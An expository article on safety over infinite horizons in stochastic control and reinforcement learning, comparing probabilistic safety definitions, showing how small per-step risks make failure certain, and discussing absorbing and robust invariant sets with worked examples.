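# Safety over infinite horizons in stochastic control and reinforcement learning

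## Random systems, safe sets and the different meanings of "safe"

Safety over infinite horizons is a topic in control theory and reinforcement learning that concerns systems subject to random disturbances at every step, such as a drone in gusty air or a walking robot on uneven ground. Researchers want to know whether such a system can stay inside a set of acceptable states forever, with what probability, and how long it will last if it cannot. Even if a controller keeps the chance of an accident small at every step, an accident can still be certain in the long run. The topic is also confusing because researchers use "safety" for at least five different requirements, and a system can meet some of them even if it is certain to fail eventually.

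Three fields have studied the problem more or less separately. Control theorists came to it from stochastic stability, the study of whether a noisy system stays near its resting point, and *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) describes safety as a generalisation of that older notion. The second field is probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science whose algorithms compute the probability that a random system meets a specification in formal logic. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) points out that the error of the usual finite approximations grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the methods do not carry over directly to infinite paths. The third and youngest field is safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and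 error to collect reward while respecting a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing that constraint and finds little analysis of how they relate.

### Chains, policies and random times

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. For example, a lamp that has a 1% chance of failing each day it is working, whatever its age, is a Markov chain with two states, working and failed. When the state is a number or a vector, engineers usually write xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, wₜ), where f is a fixed function and the noise terms w₀, w₁, … are drawn independently from one distribution. Every system of this form is a Markov chain, and under mild conditions every Markov chain can be written this way.

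A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds a choice of action, so the probabilities for the next state depend on both the present state and the action. For a heated room, the state is the temperature and the actions are heater on and heater off. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on below 19 degrees". Policies can choose at random, change with time or use the whole history. A stationary policy depends only on the present state, in the same way at every step.

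Fixing a stationary policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) gives the probability of moving from state i to state j as the sum, over actions u, of the probability that the policy picks u in state i times the probability that u leads from i to j. Checking whether a given stationary controller is safe therefore means analysing a Markov chain, and actions need to be considered separately only when designing the controller.

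The safe set S contains the states the system is allowed to occupy, and the unsafe set U contains all the others. In the heated room, S might be the temperatures from 15 to 25 degrees.

The hitting time of a set is the first step at which the system enters it, and is infinite if the system never does. T denotes the hitting time of U. If S is the interval from −4 to 4 and the states from step 0 onward are 0, 1.2, 2.9, 4.3, 1.0, then T = 3, even though the system is back in S at step 4.

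A stopping time is a random time whose arrival an observer can recognise from what has happened so far. The step at which a drone first touches its landing pad is a stopping time. The last step at which it flies above ten metres is not, because an observer at that step can't know whether the drone will fly above ten metres again. Every hitting time and every fixed deadline is a stopping time.

### A one-dimensional example

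The system x' = 0.5x + w, with safe set [−4, 4], is simple enough to analyze by hand. Here x is a single number, x' is its next value and w is fresh noise at each step. This system can arise from controlling a random walk x' = x + u + w, where u is an adjustable push. The policy u = −0.5x halves the deviation from zero at every step, before the noise is added, which gives x' = 0.5x + w.

In the Gaussian version, the noise w has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), so it is unbounded, though large values are rare. In the bounded version, w always stays within [−2, 2]; for example, it might be uniform on that interval. A standard normal draw falls outside [−2, 2] about one time in 22, and the state can leave the safe set only on such a draw.

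The risk at the next step depends on the current state. At x = 0 the next state is w, which is unsafe if it exceeds 4 in size. With Gaussian noise, this has probability about 0.00006, or one in 16,000. At x = 4 the next state is 2 + w, so any draw above 2 makes it unsafe, which has probability about 0.023, or one in 44.

### Why noise breaks the induction

Without noise, the example is x' = 0.5x, so every state in [−4, 4] moves to a state in [−2, 2], well inside the safe set. The starting state is safe by assumption, and if the state at step t is safe, so is the state at step t + 1. By induction, the state is safe at every step. The proof checks only single steps, so it doesn't require simulating a trajectory or choosing a horizon.

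Looking for such a rule does not lose generality, either. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) notes that if a noise-free system stays in the safe set forever from some starting state, the states along its path form a set that the system never leaves.

With noise, the natural counterpart of the rule is that from every safe state, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The induction now fails at its second step because it assumes that the current state is safe, while the rule guarantees only that it is probably safe and does not apply to unsafe states. In the Gaussian example, the smallest ε that works on all of [−4, 4] is about 0.023, so the rule alone guarantees only a probability of 0.977 to the power 100, or about 10%, of staying safe for 100 steps. The actual probability from x₀ =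 0 is above 94% because the state seldom comes near the edges, but proving this requires more than the one-step rule.

The argument still works if the rule holds with probability one. Each step is then safe with probability one given that the previous one was, and countably many probability-one events all occur together with probability one. The bounded version of the example meets this condition with no margin, because half of 4, plus 2, is exactly 4. The interval [−4, 4] is therefore a robust invariant set, which the system cannot leave under any disturbance that can occur. Every robust invariant set is also an absorbing set, which the system leaves with probability zero once inside.

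### Five requirements under one name

If the one-step rule holds only with high probability, it matters which probability the designer wants to limit. In the table, the system starts in S, T is the first time it reaches U, and the designer chooses the small numbers δ, ε and p.

| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at each time | P(xₜ ∈ U) ≤ δ for every t | Seen from the start, the chance of being unsafe at any one step is at most δ |
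| Limit on the per-step risk | P(xₜ₊₁ ∈ U given x₀, …, xₜ) ≤ ε whenever T > t | After any history without a failure, the chance that the next step is unsafe is at most ε |
| Limit within H steps | P(T ≤ H) ≤ δ | The chance of at least one failure by step H is at most δ |
| Limit on the chance of ever failing | P(T < ∞) ≤ δ | The chance of a failure at any time, with no end date, is at most δ |
| Limit before a stopping time τ | P(T < τ) ≤ p | The chance of a failure before τ arrives is at most p |

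All five are in use. Shen, Zhang and colleagues use the per-step risk, which statisticians call the hazard, in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. They define it as the probability that the agent breaks a user's standing rule at the next safety-critical opportunity, given everything so far. Laurenti and Lahijanian fix a horizon H and take the worst starting state in an initial set. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a single definition for both finite and infinite horizons. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) sets a threshold on the probability of reaching unsafe states, with no fixed horizon. Where a task has a natural end, τ is the step at which it ends. Wisniewski and Bujorianu require the probability that the system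 hits the forbidden set before the target to be at most p, a condition known as p-safety. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) has a similar definition, with a terminal state in place of the target.

The Gaussian example shows how these requirements differ. Let the system start at 0 and keep running after any excursion. The variance v of the state follows v' = v/4 + 1, so it climbs from 0 towards 4/3, and the probability that the state is outside [−4, 4] at any given step never exceeds about 0.00053. The system therefore meets a limit of 0.001 on that probability at every step. It does not meet the same limit on the per-step risk, which exceeds 0.001 when the state is more than about 1.8 from the centre. In the long run this happens on roughly one step in nine. The probability of ever failing is 1, because the per-step risk never drops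 below 0.00006. With bounded noise, all of these probabilities are 0.

The meaning of a safety limit depends on what happens after a failure. In *EigenSafe* (2025), a framework for assessing robot safety, a system that leaves the safe set enters a single failure state and never leaves it. Being unsafe at step t then means having failed by step t, so a limit on the probability of being unsafe that holds at every step also limits the probability of ever failing. These two limits differ for a robot that can drift out of its lane and return, but not for a drone that has crashed.

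### Which requirement implies which

If the probability of ever failing is at most δ, then so is the probability of failing at any given time, within any number of steps H, or before any stopping time τ. A bound on the probability of failure within H steps also applies at each time up to step H, but not at step H + 1. If the same δ bounds the probability of failure within H steps for every H, it also bounds the probability of ever failing. The stopping-time requirement includes both bounds as special cases: τ = H + 1 gives the bound within H steps, and τ = ∞ gives the bound on ever failing. If τ can come early, the requirement does not constrain what happens from τ onwards.

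Limits on risk at individual steps give weaker guarantees over whole trajectories. If the per-step risk is at most ε, the probability of failure within H steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which never exceeds Hε. If the probability of being unsafe at each time is at most δ, the probability of failure within H steps is at most Hδ. This follows from Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) gives the same bound in terms of safety. If the state is safe at each of N steps with probability at least s, the whole mission is safe with probability at least 1 − N + Ns. For s = 0.999, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps and 0 over 1,000.

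Boole's bound is often far too pessimistic because it ignores how failures cluster in time. It sums the probability of being unsafe at step t over all t, so a single failure lasting ten steps is counted ten times. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, instead sum the probability that t is the first unsafe step, which gives the exact probability of ever failing.

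Limits on the other quantities do not bound the per-step risk. Suppose a system moves at its first step, with probability 1%, to a safe state whose successor is certainly unsafe, and otherwise stays safe forever. Its chance of ever failing is 1%, but its per-step risk in that state is 100%. A small per-step risk also does not keep the chance of being unsafe at a late step small if the system cannot recover from a failure. The differences disappear only when the limit is exactly 0. If the chance of being unsafe at each time, the per-step risk, the chance of failing within every H, or the chance of ever failing is 0, then the other three are also 0, with probability one.

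Authors use the same terms for different requirements. In Wang and Gros (2022), *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, a "stage-wise" constraint limits the probability of a violation at a single time step. Cordiano and colleagues use "stagewise" for a constraint on the next state given a measurement of the current one, which limits the per-step risk. The term "joint chance constraint" is even more ambiguous. Wang and Gros found it used for constraints at one time step, over a whole mission, and over a controller's planning window, which is typically shorter than the mission, and they stopped using it. Cordiano and colleagues keep the term for constraints over the whole trajectory, which is the sense that matters over infinite horizons.

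The most common constraint in safe reinforcement learning limits the expected total safety cost over an episode, and is not one of the five. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision during the episode. With a suitable cost, a limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability. For example, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least the probability of one or more unsafe steps, so limiting that expected number also limits the probability. But a policy that rarely leaves the safe set, and stays out for a long time when it does, can satisfy the limit on probability and break the limit on cost.

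## How a small risk at every step adds up

To survive a thousand steps, a system has to survive the first, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on. The multiplication rule for conditional probabilities turns this into a product. Let qₜ be the probability that the system fails at step t given that it has not failed before. If the system starts in a safe state, the chance that it has not failed by step n is

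P(T > n) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) ⋯ (1 − qₙ).

The formula holds even when the steps are dependent, because each factor is conditional on surviving the earlier steps. If the per-step risk depends only on the step number, qₜ is that risk. If it also depends on the state, qₜ is the average risk over histories with no failure so far.

### Risks that add up to infinity

The chance of surviving forever is the limit of this product as n grows. If every qₜ is below 1, the limit is zero exactly when the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is infinite.

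The proof uses the inequality 1 − q ≤ e^(−q), which holds for every real number q. Applying it to each factor shows that P(T > n) is at most e^(−(q₁ + … + qₙ)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. Now suppose the sum is finite. Then the risks after some step N add up to less than 1/2, so by Boole's inequality a system that is still safe at step N fails later with probability below 1/2. The chance of reaching step N safely is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and therefore the chance of surviving forever is positive too.

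Three simple risk schedules behave very differently:

| Risk at step t | No failure in 1,000 steps | No failure in 1,000,000 steps | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36.8% | less than 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0 |
| 0.01/t | 92.8% | 86.6% | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With a constant risk of 0.001 per step, half of all systems have failed by step 693. If the risk at step t is instead 0.01/t², the risks add up to only about 0.016 over all time, nearly all of it from the first few steps. Euler's product formula for the sine gives the exact chance of surviving forever, sin(0.1π)/(0.1π), or about 98.4%.

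The risk 0.01/t lies between these cases. Its sum over n steps grows like 0.01 times the natural logarithm of n, which has no upper limit, so failure is eventually certain. But the logarithm grows so slowly that the chance of survival falls only about as fast as n to the power −0.01 and reaches one half after roughly 7 × 10²⁹ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

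Whether a system is certain to fail therefore depends on the tail of the sum. A system can be certain to fail even if nobody will ever see it fail, and no test of finite length can settle the question. For example, suppose the risk at step t is 0.01/t² for the first million steps and then stays at 10⁻¹⁴ forever. These risks add up to infinity, so the system is certain to fail. If the risk instead followed 0.01/t² forever, 98.4% of systems would never fail, but the risks in the first million steps would be identical.

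### When the risk depends on the history

In most systems the per-step risk is random because it depends on the state. The standard tool for such sums is the Borel–Cantelli lemma. Its first part says that if the probabilities of a sequence of events add up to a finite number, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. Its second part says that if the probabilities add up to infinity and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many happen. The second part would prove failure, but it rarely applies directly, because a system near the edge at one step is more likely to be near it at the next.

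Paul Lévy's conditional form of the lemma does not require the events to be independent. It uses each event's probability given everything that has happened up to the previous step. With probability one, infinitely many of the events happen if and only if these conditional probabilities add up to infinity.

To apply this to safety, let the event at step t be that the system first fails at that step. Let hₜ be the per-step risk at step t along the path the system actually takes, and set hₜ to zero once the system has failed. The system can first fail only once, so the sum h₁ + h₂ + … is finite with probability one. If the dynamics would make this sum infinite on every path without a failure, then the system fails with probability one.

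A short calculation gives the same result and a little more. The probability that the first failure comes at step t is the expected value of hₜ. Summing over all steps gives

P(T < ∞) = E[h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …],

so the chance of ever failing equals the expected total risk that the system collects before it fails. The left side is at most 1, and a random sum with a finite expected value is finite with probability one.

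Suppose half the pumps in a batch have a flaw that gives them a 0.001 risk of failing at every step, and the other half never fail. A flawed pump's total risk would be infinite if it ran forever, so it eventually fails with probability one. A pump taken at random therefore has a 50% chance of ever failing. This equals the expected total risk up to the point of failure, which is 1 for a flawed pump and 0 for a sound one, or 0.5 averaged over the batch.

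The average risk among the pumps still running starts at 0.0005 and falls to about 0.00027 after 1,000 steps. It falls because flawed pumps fail and leave the group, not because any pump becomes safer. So a falling failure rate in a fleet does not by itself show that the risk to any one machine is falling.

### A lower bound on the risk makes failure certain

In practice, engineers seldom need to add up an infinite series. It is enough to find a number of steps m and a probability b > 0 such that, from every safe state, the system fails within the next m steps with probability at least b. Then failure is certain, and

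P(T > n) ≤ (1 − b)^k, where k is the number of complete blocks of m steps in n.

The proof divides time into blocks of m steps. If the system has not failed by the start of a block, it survives the block with probability at most 1 − b, whatever safe state it is in and however it got there. The probability of surviving k blocks in a row is therefore at most (1 − b)^k, which shrinks geometrically towards zero as k grows.

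The block length matters because many systems cannot fail in a single step from most of their states. For example, suppose a robot can stand 0, 1 or 2 paces from its base and falls off a ledge at pace 3. At each step it moves one pace outwards with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns to base. It cannot fall in a single step from base, but from every safe position it falls within three steps with probability at least 0.1³ = 0.001, so the bound applies with m = 3 and b = 0.001. The bound gives at most a 37% chance of surviving 3,000 steps. The actual chance is about 7%, because the robot can also begin a fatal run of three outward moves in the middle of a block.

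In a Markov chain with finitely many states, such m and b exist if every safe state has a path of positive probability to the unsafe set. We can pick a shortest such path from each safe state, then let m be the length of the longest path picked and b the smallest of their probabilities.

A system with infinitely many states can have a positive chance of surviving forever even if failure is reachable from every state. This happens when the risk of failure at step t is 0.01/t² and the state includes a step counter. Every state then has a positive chance of failure at the next step, but no single positive lower bound b holds for all of them, and 98.4% of the systems survive forever.

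The Gaussian version of the running example meets the condition with m = 1, because its per-step risk is always between about 0.0063% and 2.3%. From any safe starting state, the chance of surviving n steps is therefore between 0.977ⁿ and 0.99994ⁿ. Because this upper bound goes to zero as n grows, the system leaves the safe set with probability one. At most 53% of runs last 10,000 steps, and at most 0.18% last 100,000.

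By themselves, these two bounds place the time by which half the runs have failed anywhere from about 30 steps to about 11,000. The lower figure can be raised for runs that start at x₀ = 0. Their chance of being outside at any one time never exceeds 0.00053, so by Boole's inequality at least half of them survive 940 steps.

Even the best controller eventually fails in this example, which used x' = x + u + w with the policy u = −0.5x. For any push u, the next state is a standard normal draw shifted by x + u. The chance that it falls outside [−4, 4] is smallest when the shift is zero, and that minimum is again 0.0063%. The policy u = −x makes the shift zero at every step, so no policy can do better, even one that uses the whole history. Half of the runs under u = −x still fail within about 11,000 steps.

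### Limits on where the system is likely to be

In the Gaussian example, the chance of being unsafe at any given time is at most 0.001, but the system is still certain to fail eventually. Control engineers have studied such limits for more than twenty years, often for swarms of vehicles.

*Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) describes vehicles that search a disaster area for survivors and must not visit certain regions too often. Let pₜ be the list of probabilities that a vehicle is in each region at time t. The simplest form of the constraint is pₜ ≤ d at every time t, where d lists a ceiling for each region. If 10,000 vehicles follow the same policy, a ceiling of 0.001 for a region means that on average at most 10 of them are there at any one time.

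The advantage of this approach is that pₜ evolves deterministically. Under a fixed stationary policy, pₜ₊₁ = Mpₜ, where M is the matrix of transition probabilities. Induction over single steps therefore works for the distribution, although it fails for the noisy state itself. If every acceptable distribution leads to another acceptable one, the limit holds forever. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe's algorithm looks for decision rules with this property. It returns a randomised policy that can change from step to step, with a guaranteed minimum expected reward over a finite horizon.

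Other work identifies the starting distributions from which a system satisfies its constraints forever. *Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints* (2012) credits a series of papers by Arapostathis and co-workers with algorithms that find the distributions from which a given policy respects upper and lower bounds at all times. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (Janak and Açıkmeşe, 2019) computes the largest such set for linear constraints and applies the method to a swarm with density limits. *Safety Constraints In Control Systems* (Janak, 2025) explains that a starting point satisfies the constraint forever exactly when it belongs to the largest subset of the constraint set that the dynamics never leave.

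The guarantee covers an infinite horizon, but it applies to the population of vehicles rather than to each one. Suppose a vehicle enters a risky region with probability 0.001 at each step and always leaves at the next. The probability that it is in the region never exceeds 0.001 at any time. Yet every such vehicle eventually enters the region, and only 37% stay out of it for the first 1,000 steps. The ceiling is sufficient if its purpose is to prevent crowding, but the designer needs a different requirement if one visit destroys the vehicle. The 2012 paper uses such a requirement, seeking policies with zero probability of moving to a forbidden state. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) also treats a trajectory as unsafe if it leaves the safe set even once during the task, and limits the probability of such trajectories.

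### Does a limit at each time make failure certain?

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) try to show that a sound definition of safety has to end at a random stopping time. They first object to limits of the form pₜ ≤ d, which they attribute to *Controlled Markov Processes With Safety State Constraints* by El Chamie, Yu and colleagues (2019). They describe that paper's notion of safety as a limit on the probability of visiting unsafe states at a given instant. Their Lemma 1 states that a policy that satisfies the limit at time t will eventually visit an unsafe state with probability one.

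An upper limit on the chance of being unsafe cannot force a system to fail, because a system that never fails satisfies every such limit.

In Lemma 1, the unsafe set is terminal, meaning that the process ends there, and there is no goal. The proof merges all unsafe states into one and defines b as the probability that the system is in it at time t. It assumes that b is above zero and below the limit. It then uses (1 − b)^(t−1) × b as the probability of being unsafe at time t, as if the system had survived t − 1 steps, each with risk b, and failed at the next. Over all t, these terms sum to 1.

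That sum is correct for the lamp that fails with the same probability every day. But b in that sum is a per-step risk, the chance that the lamp fails today given that it still works, whereas the proof defined b as the chance, seen from the start, of being in the unsafe state at time t. The two are equal at the first step but generally differ afterwards. The argument also doesn't need the limit d. Failure is certain because b is assumed to be positive and the same at every step.

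Whether the lemma's conclusion still holds depends on what b means and what happens after a failure. If b is the per-step risk, or a positive lower bound on it, the conclusion is true and follows from the block argument with m = 1. A positive risk at every step is not enough on its own, as the schedule 0.01/t² shows.

The conclusion also holds for many systems that can leave the unsafe states and come back to them. In their review of earlier research, Mazumdar and colleagues describe the 2019 work as having no terminal states, although they make the unsafe set terminal when they reconstruct its setting for the lemma. If a chain has finitely many states and is irreducible, meaning it can get from any state to any other, it visits every state infinitely often with probability one, including the unsafe ones, however low the ceiling on their probabilities. Irreducible chains are a natural case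 in this field, since Arapostathis and co-workers analysed this class when they introduced such bounds, according to *State-feedback control of Markov chains with safety bounds*. But a chain that is not irreducible may meet the same ceiling and never fail, if it can settle into a group of safe states and never leave.

The conclusion is false if the unsafe set is absorbing, as it is in the lemma's set-up, and the limit on the chance of being in that set holds at all times. A system that enters an absorbing set never leaves it, so the system is in the unsafe set at a given time exactly when it has failed by then. The same limit therefore bounds the chance of ever failing.

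A system with three states is a counterexample to Lemma 1. A drone starts in the air. At the first step it crashes with probability 0.01 and otherwise lands on a roof, and it then stays where it is forever. The probability that it has crashed is 0.01 from step 1 onwards, so it always satisfies a limit of 0.02 on the probability of being in the unsafe state. The other two states have no effective limit. Lemma 1 implies that the drone crashes with probability 1, but the actual probability is 0.01.

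The same paper gives the correct calculation. The chance of reaching the unsafe set before the goal equals the expected sum of the one-step risks along the way. For the drone, that sum has a single nonzero term, 0.01.

One could object that the roof is really a goal, which the lemma excludes. The paper does assume elsewhere that every policy reaches a terminal state within some fixed number of steps. But without a goal, the only terminal states are the unsafe ones, so this assumption alone makes the chance of being unsafe rise to 1. No policy can then keep that chance under a limit below 1 at all times, and the lemma adds nothing.

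A second counterexample has no permanently safe state that could be treated as a goal. A machine is either working or broken, and once broken it stays broken. With probability 0.01/t², the policy at step t chooses an action that is certain to break the machine, and otherwise it chooses a harmless one. The risk is positive at every step, but the chance that the machine ever breaks is below 1.7%. The example fits El Chamie and Açıkmeşe's model, which allows randomised policies that vary from step to step. It is outside the model of Mazumdar and colleagues, who consider only policies that do not change with time.

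The objection does support a weaker but useful claim that, if a system can recover from a violation, a violation can still be certain even when the chance of being unsafe at each time is limited. Mazumdar and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that probabilistic safety is inconsistent unless its definition includes a stopping time. The absorbing case contradicts this, because the limit in that case is consistent, has no stopping time and holds over an infinite horizon.

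In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning using Entropy Regularizer* (2026), the same three authors changed their model so that only the goal is terminal and the process can leave the unsafe set again. Their example is a robot that strays into an unsafe region before a correction brings it back. They explain that their earlier work made the unsafe set terminal to reduce computation. They still limit the chance that the process ever enters the unsafe set before reaching the goal, so a later recovery does not cancel the violation.

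## When a random system can stay safe forever

Failure is certain if there is a number of steps m and a fixed probability p > 0 such that, from every safe state, the system has at least probability p of failing within m steps. For a large class of systems, the converse is also true. If failure is not certain, the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves after entering, and every run that stays safe forever reaches that region or comes arbitrarily close to it.

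*On infinite-horizon probabilistic properties and stochastic bisimulation functions* (Tkachev and Abate, 2011) states this result but omits the proof for lack of space. The proof is in their longer paper on infinite-horizon specifications, whose journal version appeared in 2014. Let V(x) be the probability that a system starting at x stays in the safe set S forever. The theorem requires S to be compact. When states are made up of finitely many numbers, this means that S is bounded and includes its own boundary. The theorem also requires that a slight change in the present state only slightly changes the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state. Every system x' = f(x, w) with a continuous f has this property.

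Under these conditions, if S contains a non-empty absorbing set, V equals 1 everywhere on that set. Otherwise, V is 0 at every state, and the chance of surviving n steps shrinks geometrically with n. The largest value of V is therefore either 1 or 0, so a state can have a 70% chance of staying safe forever only if some other state has a 100% chance.

### The proof

One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in an absorbing subset of S stays safe forever with probability one. The converse is that if V > 0 at some state, then S contains an absorbing subset. Wu and colleagues give a short proof of this using the states where V is largest.

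Such states exist because S is compact and, if a sequence of states approaches x, V(x) is at least as large as any limit of V along the sequence. A function with this property attains its maximum on a compact set. V has this property because states near x can't be much safer than x. If a run from x enters the unsafe set, it enters at a point surrounded by unsafe points, since S includes its boundary. A run from a close enough state with the same noise therefore enters the unsafe set too.

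Let M be the maximum of V, and suppose M > 0. To stay safe forever, a system has to make one safe step and then stay safe forever from where it lands. So V(x) equals the average of V over the possible next states, with V counted as 0 outside S. At a state where V = M, this average is M. Since V is never above M, the next state must also have V = M with probability one. That state is safe because M is positive and V is 0 outside S.

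The system therefore moves from any maximising state to a maximising state with probability one. These states form an absorbing set, so a system that starts in one never leaves S, and M = 1.

The original proof by Tkachev and Abate differs and also gives a way to look for the absorbing set. Let A₀ = S, and let Aₙ₊₁ be the set of states in S whose next state lies in Aₙ with probability one. Then Aₙ is the set of states certain to survive n steps. These sets never grow as n increases, and their intersection is the largest absorbing subset of S. Under the theorem's conditions each Aₙ is compact, and a shrinking sequence of non-empty compact sets always has a point in common. So if S has no absorbing subset, some Aₙ is empty. The system then has a positive chance of failing within n steps from every safe state, and by compactness these chances have a common positive lower bound.

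### The running example and the size of the noise

When the noise in x' = 0.5x + w stays within [−2, 2], the safe set [−4, 4] is robust invariant, so every Aₙ equals [−4, 4].

Now let the noise be uniform on [−2.1, 2.1]. A state is certain to be safe at the next step only if 0.5|x| + 2.1 ≤ 4, so A₁ = [−3.8, 3.8]. Repeating the calculation gives A₂ = [−3.4, 3.4], A₃ = [−2.6, 2.6] and A₄ = [−1, 1], and A₅ is empty. Failure is therefore certain from every starting state, so increasing the largest disturbance by 5% has changed the chance of ever failing from 0 to 1. From x = 0, failure takes at least five large draws in a row, and the chance of failing within five steps is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Even so, by the block argument, half of all runs fail within about 170 million steps.

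With Gaussian noise, A₁ is already empty, because a single draw can push the system out of [−4, 4] from any state. The same holds for every bounded safe set when Gaussian noise of constant strength enters at each step.

### Only the range of the noise matters

Every robust invariant set is absorbing, but an absorbing set need not be robust invariant. Wu and colleagues proved that, under one more assumption, this difference does not affect whether a system can stay safe forever. They consider x' = f(x, w), with f continuous and w drawn from a known compact set D, and assume that every neighbourhood of every point of D has positive probability. A compact safe set then offers a positive chance of staying safe forever from some state if and only if it contains a non-empty compact robust invariant set.

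The set where V = 1 is absorbing and closed. If some disturbance d in D moved a state x out of this set, the landing point would have a neighbourhood outside the set, because the set is closed. Since f is continuous, all disturbances close enough to d would also move x into that neighbourhood. Together these disturbances have positive probability, so the system would leave the set with positive probability, which contradicts the set being absorbing.

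The assumption rules out cases where D is larger than it needs to be. Suppose an engineer takes D = [−3, 3] but the noise never exceeds 2 in size. Then [−4, 4] is absorbing in the running example, although it is not invariant under every disturbance in D.

The result means that whether there is any state from which the system can stay safe forever depends on which disturbances can occur, not on how likely they are. This is useful when the distribution is unknown, and Wu and colleagues use it to certify safety from noise samples. But it also makes the answer depend on events too rare to show up in data. Take x' = 0.5x + w again, with the wider safe set [−20, 20]. If the noise is standard normal but cut off at ±10, the safe set is robust invariant and the system never fails, but without the cut-off it is certain to fail eventually. A standard normal draw exceeds 10 in size with probability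 about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, so no realistic amount of data could show which model is right.

The size of the robust invariant set is also a poor guide to how safe the other states are. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the safe set is a disc of radius 1, and at each step the distance r from its centre is multiplied by the absolute value of 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where the noise d lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, d = 1, the factor is 0.9 + r², so the distance cannot grow if r² ≤ 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore a disc with 10% of the safe set's area. But d has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so a system that starts at r = 0.45, well outside the invariant disc, enters it at the first step with probability above 99.99%.

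### Noise that fades near a target

A system with unbounded noise can sometimes stay safe forever. If the noise weakens as the system approaches a target and vanishes at the target, the target is an absorbing set. Cordiano and colleagues, who mainly study optimal control under a limit on the chance of ever failing, use such systems to show that the limit can be met without bounded noise.

Their argument applies to any system whose expected squared distance from the target shrinks geometrically. A variant of the running example is x' = 0.5x + 0.5xw, with w standard normal and safe set [−4, 4]. The push from the noise is now proportional to the state. Since E[(1 + w)²] = 2, the expected value of the next state squared is 0.25x² × 2 = 0.5x², and so

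E[xₜ²] = x₀²/2ᵗ.

The system is unsafe at step t only if xₜ² exceeds 16. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a with probability at most its mean divided by a, so xₜ² exceeds 16 with probability at most x₀²/(16 × 2ᵗ). Adding these bounds over all steps from t = 1 gives a chance of ever failing of at most x₀²/16, or 6.25% when x₀ = 1. This bound is crude, and the same calculation with fourth powers lowers it to 0.65%.

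A shrinking mean square is sufficient for lasting safety but not necessary, as an example analysed by Tkachev and Abate shows. In the example, x' = σxw, where w is standard normal and the safe set is [−1, 1]. The point 0 is absorbing for every σ. From any other start, ln |x| follows a random walk with an average step of ln σ − 0.635. If the average step is negative, which means σ is below about 1.89, every start strictly between −1 and 1 has a positive chance of lasting safety. If it is zero or positive, every start except 0 fails with probability one. The expected square, however, grows whenever σ is above 1. For σ = 1.5 it more than doubles at each step, yet a system that starts close enough to 0 will probably never leave [−1, 1]. The expected square grows because a few runs become enormous, even though most shrink towards 0.

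For σ = 2, the theorem's condition holds because {0} is an absorbing set. This has no practical value, since V is 1 at that point and 0 everywhere else. An absorbing set guarantees lasting safety only for systems that start in it. How much it helps from other states depends on the dynamics around it.

### When the safe set is unbounded

A gambler starts with 10 units and in each round wins one unit with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4. Ruin means reaching 0, so the safe set is every fortune of 1 or more. This set has no absorbing subset, because a gambler with k units can lose k rounds in a row. If the theorem applied, ruin would be certain.

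In fact the gambler probably avoids ruin. Let r be the chance that the fortune ever falls one unit below its present value. A loss does this at once, and after a win the fortune has to fall by one unit twice. So r = 0.4 + 0.6r², whose solutions are 2/3 and 1. The fortune grows by 0.2 units per round on average and so tends to infinity, which rules out r = 1. Ruin requires the fortune to fall by one unit ten times, which has probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

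The theorem does not apply because the safe set is unbounded. Each fortune carries some risk of ruin, but the risk falls towards zero as the fortune grows, so no single positive lower bound holds for every fortune. A cap on wealth restores the bound. If the gambler has to give away every unit above 20, then 20 losses in a row bring ruin from any state, so ruin is certain. It takes about 49,000 rounds on average. With a cap of 100, the average rises to about 6 × 10¹⁸ rounds.

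Lasting safety is also possible when the variance of additive noise decays with time rather than with distance, as Cordiano and colleagues mention. Let x' = 0.5x + w/2ᵗ at step t, with w standard normal, x₀ = 0 and safe set [−4, 4]. The mean-square argument bounds the chance of ever failing by 1/9. The true chance is about 0.0063%, nearly all of it from the first step. The safe interval here is bounded, but the rule for the next state changes with time. Describing the system as a Markov chain with one fixed rule requires adding a clock to the state, and the clock grows without limit.

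### Gaps in the safe set and jumps in the dynamics

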